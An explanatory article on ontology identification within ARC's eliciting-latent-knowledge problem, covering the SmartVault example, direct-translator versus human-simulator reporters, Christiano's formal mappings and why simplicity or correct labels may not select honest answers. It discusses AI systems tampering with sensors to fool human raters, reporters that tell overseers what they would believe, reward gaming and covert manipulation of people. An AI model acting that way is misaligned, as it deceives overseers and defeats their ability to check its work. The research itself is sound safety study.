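# Ontology identification: mapping an AI's world model onto human concepts, and why simplicity can favour the wrong mapping

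## The problem: reading human concepts out of an unfamiliar model of the world

Ontology identification is the problem of finding the parts of an AI system's world model that correspond to human concepts. A system that predicts events well must represent something about their causes, but it may not represent them using concepts such as diamonds, rooms and thieves. The problem is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. It matters most when people cannot check the system's answers themselves.

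Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out what has become the standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them. A neural network in that system takes the camera feed so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate samples of forecast footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast footage should get the best rating. With good forecasts and a thorough search, the vault could stop thieves whose methods its owner would never understand.

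The search selects action sequences by how good the predicted footage looks to human raters. Some sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others let it go but leave a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond, and the raters cannot tell the difference. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might beat them all, and partly because it seems a bad arrangement to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is meant to guard it. They would prefer to ask the AI whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A network that correctly forecasts the output of a hacked camera must have accounted for the hack somewhere in its computation. A truthful answer would let people reject the plan, even if they understood nothing else about it.

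### World models, hidden variables and short descriptions

A world model is the internal representation a person or machine uses to predict events and observations. Christiano's earlier essay *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes a simple version with four parts: the possible histories of the world, a probability for each history, the possible observations (such as videos), and a rule that determines what would be observed in each history. The model's ontology is the set of variables it uses to describe those histories. Two models can predict the same video of a garden even if one represents the garden in terms of trees and the other uses a plant taxonomy with no category for "tree".

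Most of what people care about in the SmartVault is latent, meaning that they do not observe it directly and have to infer it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of weather reports that record temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. Sunshine is latent here, but it influences the readings, so people can guess at it from them. Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stopped being latent for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in September 1846. A machine may have an advantage over its questioner even when both receive the same data. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that streams its laser-ranging data to a human operator, who receives every point but cannot interpret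 them.

A Bayes net is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which, with a probability rule at each node. A simple example has three nodes: whether a thief has the diamond, whether someone has hacked the camera, and what the camera shows. Arrows run from the first two to the third. Suppose that theft has a probability of 1 in 10 and hacking, independently, 1 in 100, that a hacked camera always shows a diamond, and that a camera that hasn't been hacked shows the truth. An observer who sees a diamond on the screen should put the probability of theft at 0.001/0.901, or about 1 in 900. If the observer also knows that the camera has been hacked, the probability goes back to 1 in 10, because a hacked camera shows a diamond whether or not the real one has been stolen.

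As a test case, Christiano and colleagues assume that the vault's AI forecasts by inference in a very large Bayes net, and that people answer questions by inference in a different one. They do not believe that real networks or real people are so orderly. But they reason that a training method that produces honest answers from messy systems should also work on a neat one, because messiness is unlikely to make the task easier.

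The forecasting network is called the predictor. The reporter is a component that takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms. Suppose a person's net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor's net has a node for every position (x, y, z) that records what is there. A good reporter searches the positions for the diamond and looks up which human value its coordinates fall under. This is the intended mapping, and a reporter that uses it is a direct translator. A human simulator uses an indirect mapping, which works out what a person would believe on seeing the forecast footage. The two reporters give the same answers except when the footage would mislead a person.

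If two reporters give the same answers on everything people can check, the choice between them has to depend on something else, and simplicity is an obvious candidate. The description length of a function is the number of bits needed to specify it in some fixed language. A simplicity prior is a preference, before any data, for shorter descriptions. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) sets out the standard form, in which a hypothesis of n bits gets weight 2⁻ⁿ. The number of possible hypotheses doubles with every bit, so each longer one gets a smaller share of the weight. On this prior, a reporter 20 bits long starts with 1,024 times the weight of one 30 bits long, and if both fit the training answers perfectly, those answers don't change the ratio. Neural-network training does not literally apply such a prior, and how closely it approximates one is a separate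 question.

### From a goal that must survive to a model nobody wrote

The problem is older than the SmartVault. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, credits its first definition to de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc considered an agent whose programmers write its goal in terms of a model they understand. If the agent then finds a better model, the goal may have no clear meaning in it, which he called an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by how atoms move. In a quantum model, atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so the agent no longer has anything to apply its goal to.

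Defining the goal on the agent's sensory input would avoid the crisis, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. Soares makes the same objection using an agent that is rewarded whenever smiling faces appear in its video feed. A capable agent would put a photograph in front of the camera and keep it there. So the goal has to refer to something in the world, not to the observations themselves, and someone has to locate that thing in the model. De Blanc proposed matching states of the old model to states of the new one by how they behave, and tried this on an agent that believes its corridor has four positions and then discovers that it has five. He described the method as ad hoc and as intractable for large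 models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the problem its best-known form in *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, an explanatory website he founded. The task is to write a program with unlimited computing power that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems well defined, since diamond can be measured by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the programmers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, and even if they do, they may not know how to find them in the program's representation of its surroundings.

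Yudkowsky then supposes that the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. They restrict the agent to hypotheses in which atoms are the basic objects, label carbon with the number 6, and have the agent count objects of type 6 bonded to exactly four others of type 6. Later the agent encounters evidence for nuclear and quantum physics. A person with common sense would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and would carry the goal over to the new description. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding, and had no candidate formula for it. The agent cannot consider that conclusion, because its hypotheses must treat atoms as basic. The simplest hypothesis it can consider is that a gigantic computer, built of fundamental atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It therefore tries to make diamonds in the universe outside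 that computer, with consequences for our universe that are hard to foresee.

Yudkowsky labels this example unrealistic, but the same entry also makes a more practical point. An agent with limited computing power would not model everything atom by atom. It would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and its most efficient way of representing a diamond could change long before it discovered any new physics. Ontology identification would then be an ordinary engineering problem that arises early.

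Christiano and colleagues explicitly credit the problem to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and Soares worked there, and the institute had published de Blanc's paper under an earlier name. Christiano and colleagues also note that John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* poses essentially the same question. Wentworth starts by observing that human values depend on latent variables in people's own world models, so anyone who wants to give a machine those values has to say what the variables correspond to outside people's heads. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of Christiano and colleagues' report, likewise describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

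The 2021 report changed the setting. In de Blanc's version, the programmers understand the first model, and the goal has to survive the agent's move to a second. In ARC's version, the model is produced by gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters in small steps to reduce its error, so people face unfamiliar variables from the start. In 2016 Pärnpuu could still write that the problem had no practical importance, because programmers either designed a system's representations themselves or controlled the training and tested the result. In the SmartVault example, people can't rely on such a test in exactly the cases that matter. Christiano and colleagues regard their change as mostly one of framing. That seems too modest, because the change replaces the question of what a goal ought to mean after a scientific revolution with the question of which of several functions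 a training process will find, and people can write those functions down and compare them.

### How the two ontologies might differ

The standard example of an ontology mismatch is a difference in fundamental physics. People might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI models the world as atoms, or use the standard model of particle physics while the AI models vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find such mismatches useful for simple examples but unlikely to happen. If one did happen, they expect it to be one of the easier cases, because human science is good at tracking how new physical structures implement old ones.

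A mismatch can also arise when the AI's model works at a higher level than human concepts. An AI might make long-range predictions from principles about memes and societies that never mention what any individual believes or wants. Those principles could in theory be translated into claims about individuals. But the AI should still be good at predicting what individuals will say, and the danger is that a reporter could use those predictions instead of doing the translation.

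But ARC's main worry is about mismatches that are neither lower-level nor higher-level, and that a person might not recognize as involving abstractions at all. The report's example is large language models. Researchers could recognize some structures in these models' internal activity, but could not make sense of a good deal of it. Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that such models reason mostly in human concepts that nobody had yet located. They also thought that some of the reasoning might be alien, have no short explanation, and become harder to follow as the models' abilities grow. This was a tentative judgment about the networks of 2021. The case for taking such mismatches seriously rests more on the lack of any argument against them than on an observed example.

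Ontology identification is one part of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the wider problem of training an AI to report what it knows, whatever form its internal workings take. Ontology identification is the special case in which the predictor performs inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, so the main task left is to find the correspondence. The other large difficulty ARC names is learned optimization. A predictor might itself run a learning process to build faster models of parts of the world, or acquire goal-directed habits of reasoning, and then there would be no single fixed model to translate. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the two difficulties can be separated cleanly, and they distrust research that assumes one is solved in order to work on the other. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining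 work.

### When a model "knows" something

All of this depends on the claim that the predictor in some sense knows where the diamond is. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and does not expect one before someone solves the problem, but it has a list of informal tests for it. If a system passes all of them and still gives the wrong answer, ARC counts that as compelling evidence against the method that trained it.

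Some of the tests concern the question. It must be about something definite in the outside world, its meaning must be plain both in the case at hand and in the relevant training examples, and the right and wrong answers must be far apart. The thing in question must also have observable effects that people roughly understand. Other tests require the AI to understand language well enough to predict what people would say about the relevant concepts, including in hypothetical cases. The remaining tests concern the AI's computation and output. Some feature of the computation must track the thing in question, and that tracking must improve the AI's performance on its own training task. On the particular input, the AI's output must also fit the true state of affairs much better than it would fit the state of affairs its answer describes.

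The tests about the inside of the model are the demanding ones, and a model may pass them for one question about a robbery but not for another. Suppose the hack is perfect, so that the camera shows a diamond whatever happens. The footage then no longer depends on the diamond, and a network could predict it without representing whether the thief took the diamond. The network would still have to represent the hack, because a prediction that ignored it would be wrong whenever the diamond was gone but the camera still showed it. The case for attributing knowledge to the model is therefore strongest for questions about whether the sensors are working, which are the questions ARC most wants answered.

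Christiano and colleagues concede that their tests ultimately rely on human judgment. They argue that the proposals they examine fail in cases where nobody would dispute what the AI knew, so a sharper definition would not yet change any verdict. This defence is fair but limited, since the tests can show that a method fails but were never meant to certify that one works.

ARC limits itself to what it calls narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and that have a clear answer for anyone who understood what had happened. Whether the diamond is still there has a clear answer if a thief swaps it for a fake, but not if someone replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years. In less clear cases, ARC wants the reporter to distinguish the ordinary explanation of what people see from the abnormal ones. Suppose an AI describes the world as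 constantly changing fields, and a person asks it whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. Normally, it should say yes. If someone has meanwhile substituted a lookalike, it is clearly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation is still wrong if the chair was replaced piece by piece, even though people could argue about whether it is the "same" chair.

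Some human concepts, such as miasma, are too vague for any statement about them to be unambiguously false. Suppose people believe that miasma causes influenza, while the AI models viruses. ARC would like the reporter to say "miasma" when ten guests at a party catch influenza, but not when someone has poisoned them. Because the concept is so vague, however, ARC would never count a failure in this case against a training method.

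The restriction is partly methodological, since clear failures are easier to agree on, but it also reflects a view about safety. Christiano and colleagues think that if AI systems can keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. They also think something has already gone wrong if it is debatable whether the people in a predicted future are alive and well.

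There are two objections to this. In his entry, Yudkowsky stresses that carrying a concept over to a new ontology often means deciding a question of value, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon or, more consequentially, whether a chimpanzee counts as a person once persons are described by their cognitive parts. Narrow elicitation only postpones such questions. Christiano raises the second objection against his own approach in his earlier essay. Any mapping into human concepts discards information, so if a plan involves tiny machines for which people have no concept, a faithful translation might show people in control of events that the machines are steering. He tentatively replies that events people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand, and that one can ask about those consequences. That seems right for a robbery, but it is less reassuring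 if the machines bias people's own deliberation by amounts that look like chance. Christiano considers this case too, and hopes to detect it by noticing that the supposedly random events all favour the same outcome.

Friedl and colleagues had given a formal account of ELK by 2026, but it does not cover this part of the problem. They define an honest answer as the value that the agent's own model makes most probable for the variable in question. This requires the variable to exist in the agent's model, so they assume that the model and the true environment share the same variables, and they leave ontology mismatch to future work. Their definition therefore leaves open what an honest answer would be when a person asks about something that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

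## Two ways to answer a question: direct correspondence and inference from predicted observations

To answer a person's question about a diamond, an AI needs some link between its own variables and that person's idea of a diamond. Christiano makes this link precise in an earlier essay on world model mismatches. He writes both world models in the same form and defines two maps from the AI's model to the person's. One map matches states of the world directly, while the other infers them from what the camera would show.

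### Two models and two maps

Christiano writes the human model as W = (S, P, Ω, O), where S is the set of possible histories, P gives their probabilities, Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives the observation each history would produce. P reflects both how things usually start out (cars are probably on the road and fish in the ocean) and how they tend to develop. The AI's model, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), has its own histories, probabilities and observation rule, but shares Ω because the person and the AI are explaining the same videos.

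Questions in ordinary language have a clear meaning only in the human model. Christiano represents this with a function Answer(q, p), which takes a question q and a probability distribution p over S and returns an answer. For the question "Is there a cat in the room?", it might return "there was until recently, but it probably left just now". An AI that reasons about S′ therefore has to turn its conclusions into a distribution over S before it can use this function.

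The intended mapping is a function c from S′ to S. It takes each history in the AI's model to the human history it corresponds to, for example by grouping parts into objects or sorting plants into the categories people use. An AI that uses it computes

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

Given the observation ω, this method computes how probable each history is in the AI's model, uses c to translate those histories into human ones, and answers the question from the resulting probabilities. If c maps several AI histories to the same human history, the method adds their probabilities.

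A person who saw ω would use only the human model:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

HumanAnswer computes how probable each history is in the person's model, given the observation ω, and answers from those probabilities. Christiano assumes an ideal reasoner here, so any mistake in HumanAnswer comes from the person's model or the limits of the evidence.

An AI can copy HumanAnswer without having c at all. In effect it then uses the indirect mapping,

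c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

To compute c*, we take a history in the AI's model, work out what the camera would show, and find how probable each history in the human's model would be to someone who saw that footage. The result is a probability distribution because the same footage usually fits more than one history. In ARC's report, the direct translator uses c and the human simulator uses c*.

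### The same footage, two answers

Suppose the footage shows the diamond on its pedestal. The AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to a history in which a thief has taken the diamond and left a fake image in front of the camera, and 0.1 to one in which the diamond is present. The person's prior probability that the diamond is present is 0.99. The person also thinks the camera will certainly show a diamond if it is present, and has a 0.02 chance of showing one if it is absent. How probable is it that the diamond is in the room?

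The intended mapping takes the first history to "absent" and the second to "present", so the answer is 0.10. The indirect mapping applies Bayes' rule in the human model:

P(present | diamond on camera) = (0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.02) = 0.99 / 0.9902 ≈ 0.9998.

This calculation does not use the AI's 0.9. The indirect answer would be the same if that number were 0.5 or 0.999999, as long as both histories put a diamond on the screen.

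Suppose the thief takes the diamond but leaves the camera alone, so it shows an empty pedestal. Both mappings give a probability of 0. If nobody has touched anything and the AI is certain the diamond is there, the intended answer is 1 and the indirect answer is still 0.9998. The difference of 0.0002 is the person's remaining doubt about the camera and would hardly matter to anyone checking the answers.

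Friedl and colleagues use a version in which the reporter names only the most probable value. In the first case, the honest answer is "absent", while what they call the evaluation simulator gives the evaluator's best guess, "present". They use the broader term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. Their evaluator reasons with the correct model of the environment and lacks only information, an assumption they concede is too optimistic. HumanAnswer uses the person's own P and O, so it can also be wrong because the person misunderstands how the world works.

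That second source of error matters even when people see everything. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, define a similar pair of functions for human feedback. A function λ gives the extent to which each feature people care about is present in an AI's behaviour, and a function ε gives the extent to which a person believes each feature is present after seeing an observation. So λ corresponds to c, and ε, applied to what the person sees, corresponds to c*. Their example is an early experiment in which evaluators sometimes thought an AI had grasped a ball with a simulated robot hand when the hand was only in front of the ball. More cameras might have corrected that mistake, but further observations would not help someone who can read every line of a mathematical proof and still cannot tell whether it is correct.

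Lang and Forré also use the indirect mapping to infer what a person values. If a person rewards the robot hand, and a trainer knows the person believed it was holding the ball, the trainer can infer that the person values grasping and can reward real grasps from then on. In the vault example, suppose a person scores the fake footage at 0.9998 points and believes with probability 0.9998 that the diamond is safe. A safe diamond must then be worth one point to that person, and λ gives the theft its true value of zero.

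That last step still needs λ, or a substitute for it. Lang and Forré propose using the internal features of a capable AI model, provided that some linear function would translate them into human features. The method needs only that this function exists, so nobody would have to find it. But the same function must also correctly translate a second set of features, which stand for what the person believes. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal.

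### Real and fake

Christiano uses two situations to show where the mappings differ. In the AI's model, REAL′ is a situation in which a cat is in the room, and FAKE′ is one in which someone has hacked the camera to show a video of a cat. The human model has counterparts, REAL and FAKE. People know that cameras can be hacked, even if the details of the hack would look like random noise to them.

| Situation in the AI's model | What the camera shows | Result of c | Result of c* |
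|---|---|---|---|
| REAL′: a cat is in the room | A cat | REAL | Almost certainly REAL |
| FAKE′: someone has hacked the camera | The same cat | FAKE | Almost certainly REAL |
| A clumsier hack, with visible faults | A cat that looks wrong | Close to FAKE | Close to FAKE |

In the second row, the human model contains the right concept, but c* does not select it because, by definition, c* depends on the AI's state only through O′(s′), the predicted footage. It therefore gives the same result for any two states with the same footage. A more suspicious person would have a different P, but this would change the first two rows equally. Only a further observation that differs between REAL′ and FAKE′ could separate them. The table also shows that a small flaw in the fake can completely change the result of c*, which is why Christiano considered requiring the mapping to be continuous.

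*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a note later superseded by ARC's report, constructs such a pair in a world simple enough to program. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The AI models every cell. The person sees only a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 blocks, each covering 10⁷ by 10⁷ cells, which shows how many cells are alive in each block and refreshes every 10⁸ steps. The human model contains still life (which never changes), soup (which changes unpredictably) and gliders (small patterns that move diagonally). O removes these labels and leaves the counts, while O′ adds up the living cells in each block.

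Suppose some soup could keep its cell counts constant. It would look like still life on the person's screen, so c* would label it still life, while c would label it soup. In the note's example, people have built thick walls of still life to protect a glider, because contact with soup could change the glider's path. An adversary then turns part of a wall into this self-regulating soup and gets through to the glider. An AI that uses c* would report that the wall is intact.

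### Answering to please the judge

A training process need not reward an AI for matching a person's answers. It might reward answers that a person approves of after seeing what happened. For this case Christiano defines a third way of answering. Let p be the distribution over human histories that the AI reports, and let r(p, ω) be the reward a person gives it after seeing ω. Then

InstrumentalAnswer = the p that maximises E[r(p, ω)], with ω drawn from W′.

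To answer a question by inference from predicted observations, a system uses the AI's model to forecast the footage, works out how much reward a person who saw that footage would give each possible answer, and chooses the answer with the highest expected reward.

The name comes from a distinction Christiano had drawn in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. An AI with the "intended policy" answers honestly, to the best of its ability. An AI with the "instrumental policy" games the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), for example by predicting what a person would say. It answers well only as long as good answers lower the loss. Trainers could change the loss function, but an AI could try to game the new one too.

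Whether InstrumentalAnswer differs from HumanAnswer depends on the reward. In the vault example, with a diamond on the screen, p is now the reported probability that the diamond is present. The person believes it is present with probability 0.9998 and scores each answer by its expected reward under that belief. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability reported for the true outcome, the best answer is 0.9998, so InstrumentalAnswer and HumanAnswer coincide. If the reward is that probability itself, the expected reward is 0.9998p + 0.0002(1 − p), which increases with p, so the best answer is 1 and the two differ.

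When the footage is genuine and the AI is certain the diamond is there, this second rule gives IntendedAnswer a score of 0.9998 and HumanAnswer 0.9996. HumanAnswer does slightly worse because it spreads its probability over every history that fits the footage, including the unlikely fake. Christiano made the same point more generally, arguing that a penalty for uncertainty could make the intended answer score better than the human one. But InstrumentalAnswer scores 0.9998 whether the footage is genuine or fake, while IntendedAnswer drops to 0.10 when it is fake. A rule that excludes HumanAnswer may therefore not exclude InstrumentalAnswer, and Christiano judged the two to be about equally simple.

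### What the intended mapping leaves out

Even a perfect c loses information. Suppose the AI models bacteria, while people have the concept of being sick but not of bacteria. Then c discards everything about which bacteria live where, and the effects of those details look like chance to people. If Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will do her no harm, c may still have to classify her as "sick" or "not sick". Christiano thought it would be better for the AI to convey the nuance, even if it could not explain its whole model, but he did not think safety required this.

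If we apply the miasma example from ARC's report to the party, c should give "miasma" for the influenza but not for the poisoning. c* might give it for both, because a person who saw ten sick guests could well infer miasma. So c preserves the difference between an outbreak and a crime, but it leaves out the virus, and someone told only that there was miasma would understand influenza no better than before.

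A correct translation may even describe something that people consider practically impossible. The Game of Life note gives the example of glider guns, patterns that keep producing gliders. The person in the note has no concept of a glider gun and thinks that soup occasionally produces a glider by chance. If the AI predicts a billion gliders, c translates this as a billion gliders, which has almost no probability under P. The person learns what will happen but not why. The note compares this to an AI telling someone who knows nothing about nanotechnology that a sandcastle is about to appear in their bedroom.

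The most serious case is the tiny machines that steer events unnoticed. Christiano originally expected this to be a severe problem but tentatively came to think it probably wasn't. His main reason is the hope, which underlies narrow elicitation, that people can leave hard questions to their future selves, who would eventually learn about the machines and could then decide what to do.

Christiano and colleagues turn this into a rough procedure. A person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now, using plain questions such as whether each has had enough to eat. They choose one to delegate to, and that version chooses the next delegate in the same way. After many rounds, the AI picks the action it predicts the final delegate would like. At each step, the person needs to understand only what happens over the next day.

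One objection is that the harm might take decades to appear, while the AI looks only a few weeks ahead. Christiano replies that an AI able to cause such harm deliberately, or to prevent it, must do some abstract reasoning about long-term effects. People would then need answers based on that reasoning rather than a description of the machines. If computers built out of the machines did the reasoning instead, the AI would still have to simulate them or understand why they act as they do, and that knowledge could be translated.

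ARC's report is less reassuring about manipulation. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his neurons make him say 7. ARC would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people have no better explanation of such a choice anyway. But if she asks for the capital of France and a machine that has replaced part of his brain makes him say "Paris", saying that he learned it in school would be plainly wrong. The intended mapping therefore reveals interference with a process that people have a model of, but it can't distinguish noise from a clever plan when people would have attributed the outcome to chance.

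A single push of the second kind could be enough. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides to spend their time making paperclips, and nothing in their deliberation in between looks wrong. Christiano's earlier idea was to look for a series of apparently random events that all favour paperclips, but this case has only one event. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose comparing many possible worlds. Before watching, the viewer would have had no strong preference among a large number of advertisements, and after almost any of the others they would have thought the paperclip outcome was bad. That would be a reason to suspect the actual result even if nobody understood how the advertisement worked.

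This comparison requires the AI to say what would have happened in worlds that did not occur, including worlds in which an adversary acted differently. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether an AI could answer such questions, even if it answers all ordinary questions honestly. The comparison can also give the wrong result. Suppose that most changes to the normal mixture of air would slowly drive people mad without any visible sign. Madness would then be the usual outcome across all possible atmospheres, so sanity would look suspicious. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a presumption in favour of the conditions to which people are adapted. The case for tolerating what c leaves out is thus strong for a stolen diamond, but for the slow corruption of human judgment it depends on a second method that nobody has worked out.

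## Why correct training labels do not settle which mapping is learned

An obvious way to separate the direct translator from the human simulator is to train on footage that would mislead a person, using labels from someone who knows what really happened. Christiano and colleagues try several ways of getting those labels. They treat the search for a training method as a game between a "builder", who proposes a method, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The situation must be consistent but need not be likely, because ARC wants methods that keep working however capable models become.

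### Four sources of labels

The simplest method uses only questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does and easily spot any tampering it attempts. People label these episodes and train a reporter on the labels by gradient descent. They hope the reporter will then answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow. This is plausible, because the predictor already represents what is happening and the reporter may only have to translate it. But the human simulator also answers every training question correctly, so it has the same training loss as the honest reporter.

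Suppose instead that a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities, each of which a person could find if they looked for it. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer gives a wrong answer, and training penalizes it.

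The breaker's answer is a reporter that simulates a more careful person. It does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, so it checks all hundred vulnerabilities and finds number 9. Perfect inference would take too much computation, but the reporter only has to catch the tricks that the predictor catches. If the predictor misses one, the direct translator gets the answer wrong too. The two reporters therefore do equally well in training again. They give different answers later, when the vault's AI uses an attack based on physics that people don't know, such as a property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The simulated person can't find the cause of the tampering, however carefully they check, because it is missing from their model.

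People could learn about the transistors with help from AI. Researchers have proposed ways to train trustworthy assistants for such work, including debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants honestly explain what they discover. The operator can then stage tampering that a reporter using the original human model would miss.

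The breaker now objects that there is no reason to expect science and gradient descent to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Gradient descent makes whatever changes improve a predictor's forecasts, while science improves human understanding through steps that people can follow. A system that explains why a protein folds as it does could take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape. ARC wants a solution that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the vault's AI, and within that limit the assistants may never get as far as the transistors. A bad reporter could then match every label by simulating people who have the best understanding the limit allows.

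The fourth method, imitative generalization, uses optimization to improve the human model directly. It learns to predict what forecasts a person would make after each possible change to their Bayes net, then searches for the change that gives the best forecasts. People then adopt the new model and use it to operate the vault and label the results. If the search finds the best model that the computing budget allows, human understanding should no longer lag behind the predictor's.

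### When the best model contains no diamond

Imitative generalization produces useful labels only if the model people adopt still contains their familiar concepts. ARC would like the search to add a better account of transistors to a model that keeps diamonds and robbers. But the search selects only for good forecasts, and the model that forecasts best may have no variable for a diamond. A person who adopted it could predict the footage extremely well but not know how to label anything else.

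The other three methods failed because their labels, though correct, did not cover the cases that mattered. Here, people have a model that covers those cases but can't use it to produce the labels. The ontology mismatch is now between the person's old model and their new one, rather than between the person and the AI.

Christiano and colleagues do not think this makes the problem hopeless. They compare it to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe, along with a program that turns its states into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules themselves, but only a few years to find familiar objects in a running copy, and the right correspondence might be obvious once found. ARC still wants a description of how people would recognize that correspondence in any model they might receive. Until someone provides one, people still have only a model that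 forecasts well, some labelled examples and a search that may find the human simulator.

The four counterexamples show that a bad reporter can fit the data, but not that training would find it. Each improvement to the labels also gives the bad reporter more to simulate, since it has to reproduce the reasoning of an expert with assistants instead of a single observer. Christiano's earlier *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* tries to exploit this by proposing a more complex labelling process to favour the intended mapping. Better labels might therefore help by making the indirect mapping require more computation, even if it still gives the right answers on all the training data.

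### Mistakes in the labels

If the labels instead contain people's systematic mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator, because it reproduces the mistakes. Yudkowsky describes the underlying difficulty in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. One person puts a strawberry on a pedestal, and a second person looks at it and presses a button to classify it. The designers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but the training data record which button the second person pressed. To predict the button as accurately as possible, the AI has to model that person, including their errors.

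A few systematic mistakes in the labels could be enough to favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose, for illustration, that a simplicity prior favours the direct translator by 30 bits, a factor of about a billion, and that each systematic mistake reduces its weight relative to the human simulator by 10 bits, a factor of 1,024. Three mistakes would cancel the advantage, and a fourth would put the human simulator ahead by a factor of 1,024.

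The first of several remedies Christiano and colleagues suggest is to stop training the reporter to give exactly the answer a person would give. Instead, the trainer generates an alternative to each answer and assigns a loss of 1 if the answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. The reporter then incurs no loss for an honest answer that a person would merely have worded differently. This is harder to apply to probabilities, because even if an event happened, it may not be clear that "10% likely" was a worse answer than "90% likely". ARC avoids this problem by having the predictor sample one definite state of the world, which the reporter then answers questions about. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the probability.

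ARC also proposes training an AI critic to point out how a human judgment might be wrong. The critic can often leave people too unsure to give a label, as long as they remain confident in enough cases. Christiano and colleagues mention an error rate of one in a billion and do not consider that level of confidence extraordinary, which seems optimistic for judgments about a scene that someone may have staged. However, they argue that an AI that can predict both human judgments and the truth should be able to find flaws in those judgments fairly easily.

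If the reporter could learn from fewer examples, people would have fewer chances to make a mistake. If it needs only 10,000 examples, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. But the method that speeds up learning must not favour the human simulator, and ARC suspects that letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor might favour it. The hardest cases, where the direct translator is complex compared with the predictor, may also need a lot of data.

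The last remedy is to find the few most harmful labels. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour. Trainers could apply them to situations in which the two reporters disagree, find the examples that push training towards the human simulator, and check or discard them. This works best if training would have favoured the direct translator without those examples, so ARC treats label errors as secondary and concentrates on which reporter training favours when the labels are perfect. Removing the errors would still not be enough. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* points out that training might then produce HumanAnswer instead of a flawed human approximation to it, and HumanAnswer still infers the state of the room from the footage.

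### What perfect feedback can guarantee

Friedl and colleagues prove theorems about both of these problems, mistaken labels and correct labels that fit two reporters. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the reward it receives. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it decides. Developers cannot base the reward directly on variables they do not observe, so no arrow runs from these latent variables to the reward.

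An answer is truthful if it matches the actual state of the world, and honest if it is the agent's best guess. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and the referee believes them, the call is honest but not truthful, because the referee lacked information. If a referee wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct report, the call is also honest but not truthful, this time because the referee had a bad model of the situation. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide once an agent is capable enough and its observations are sufficient to determine the answer.

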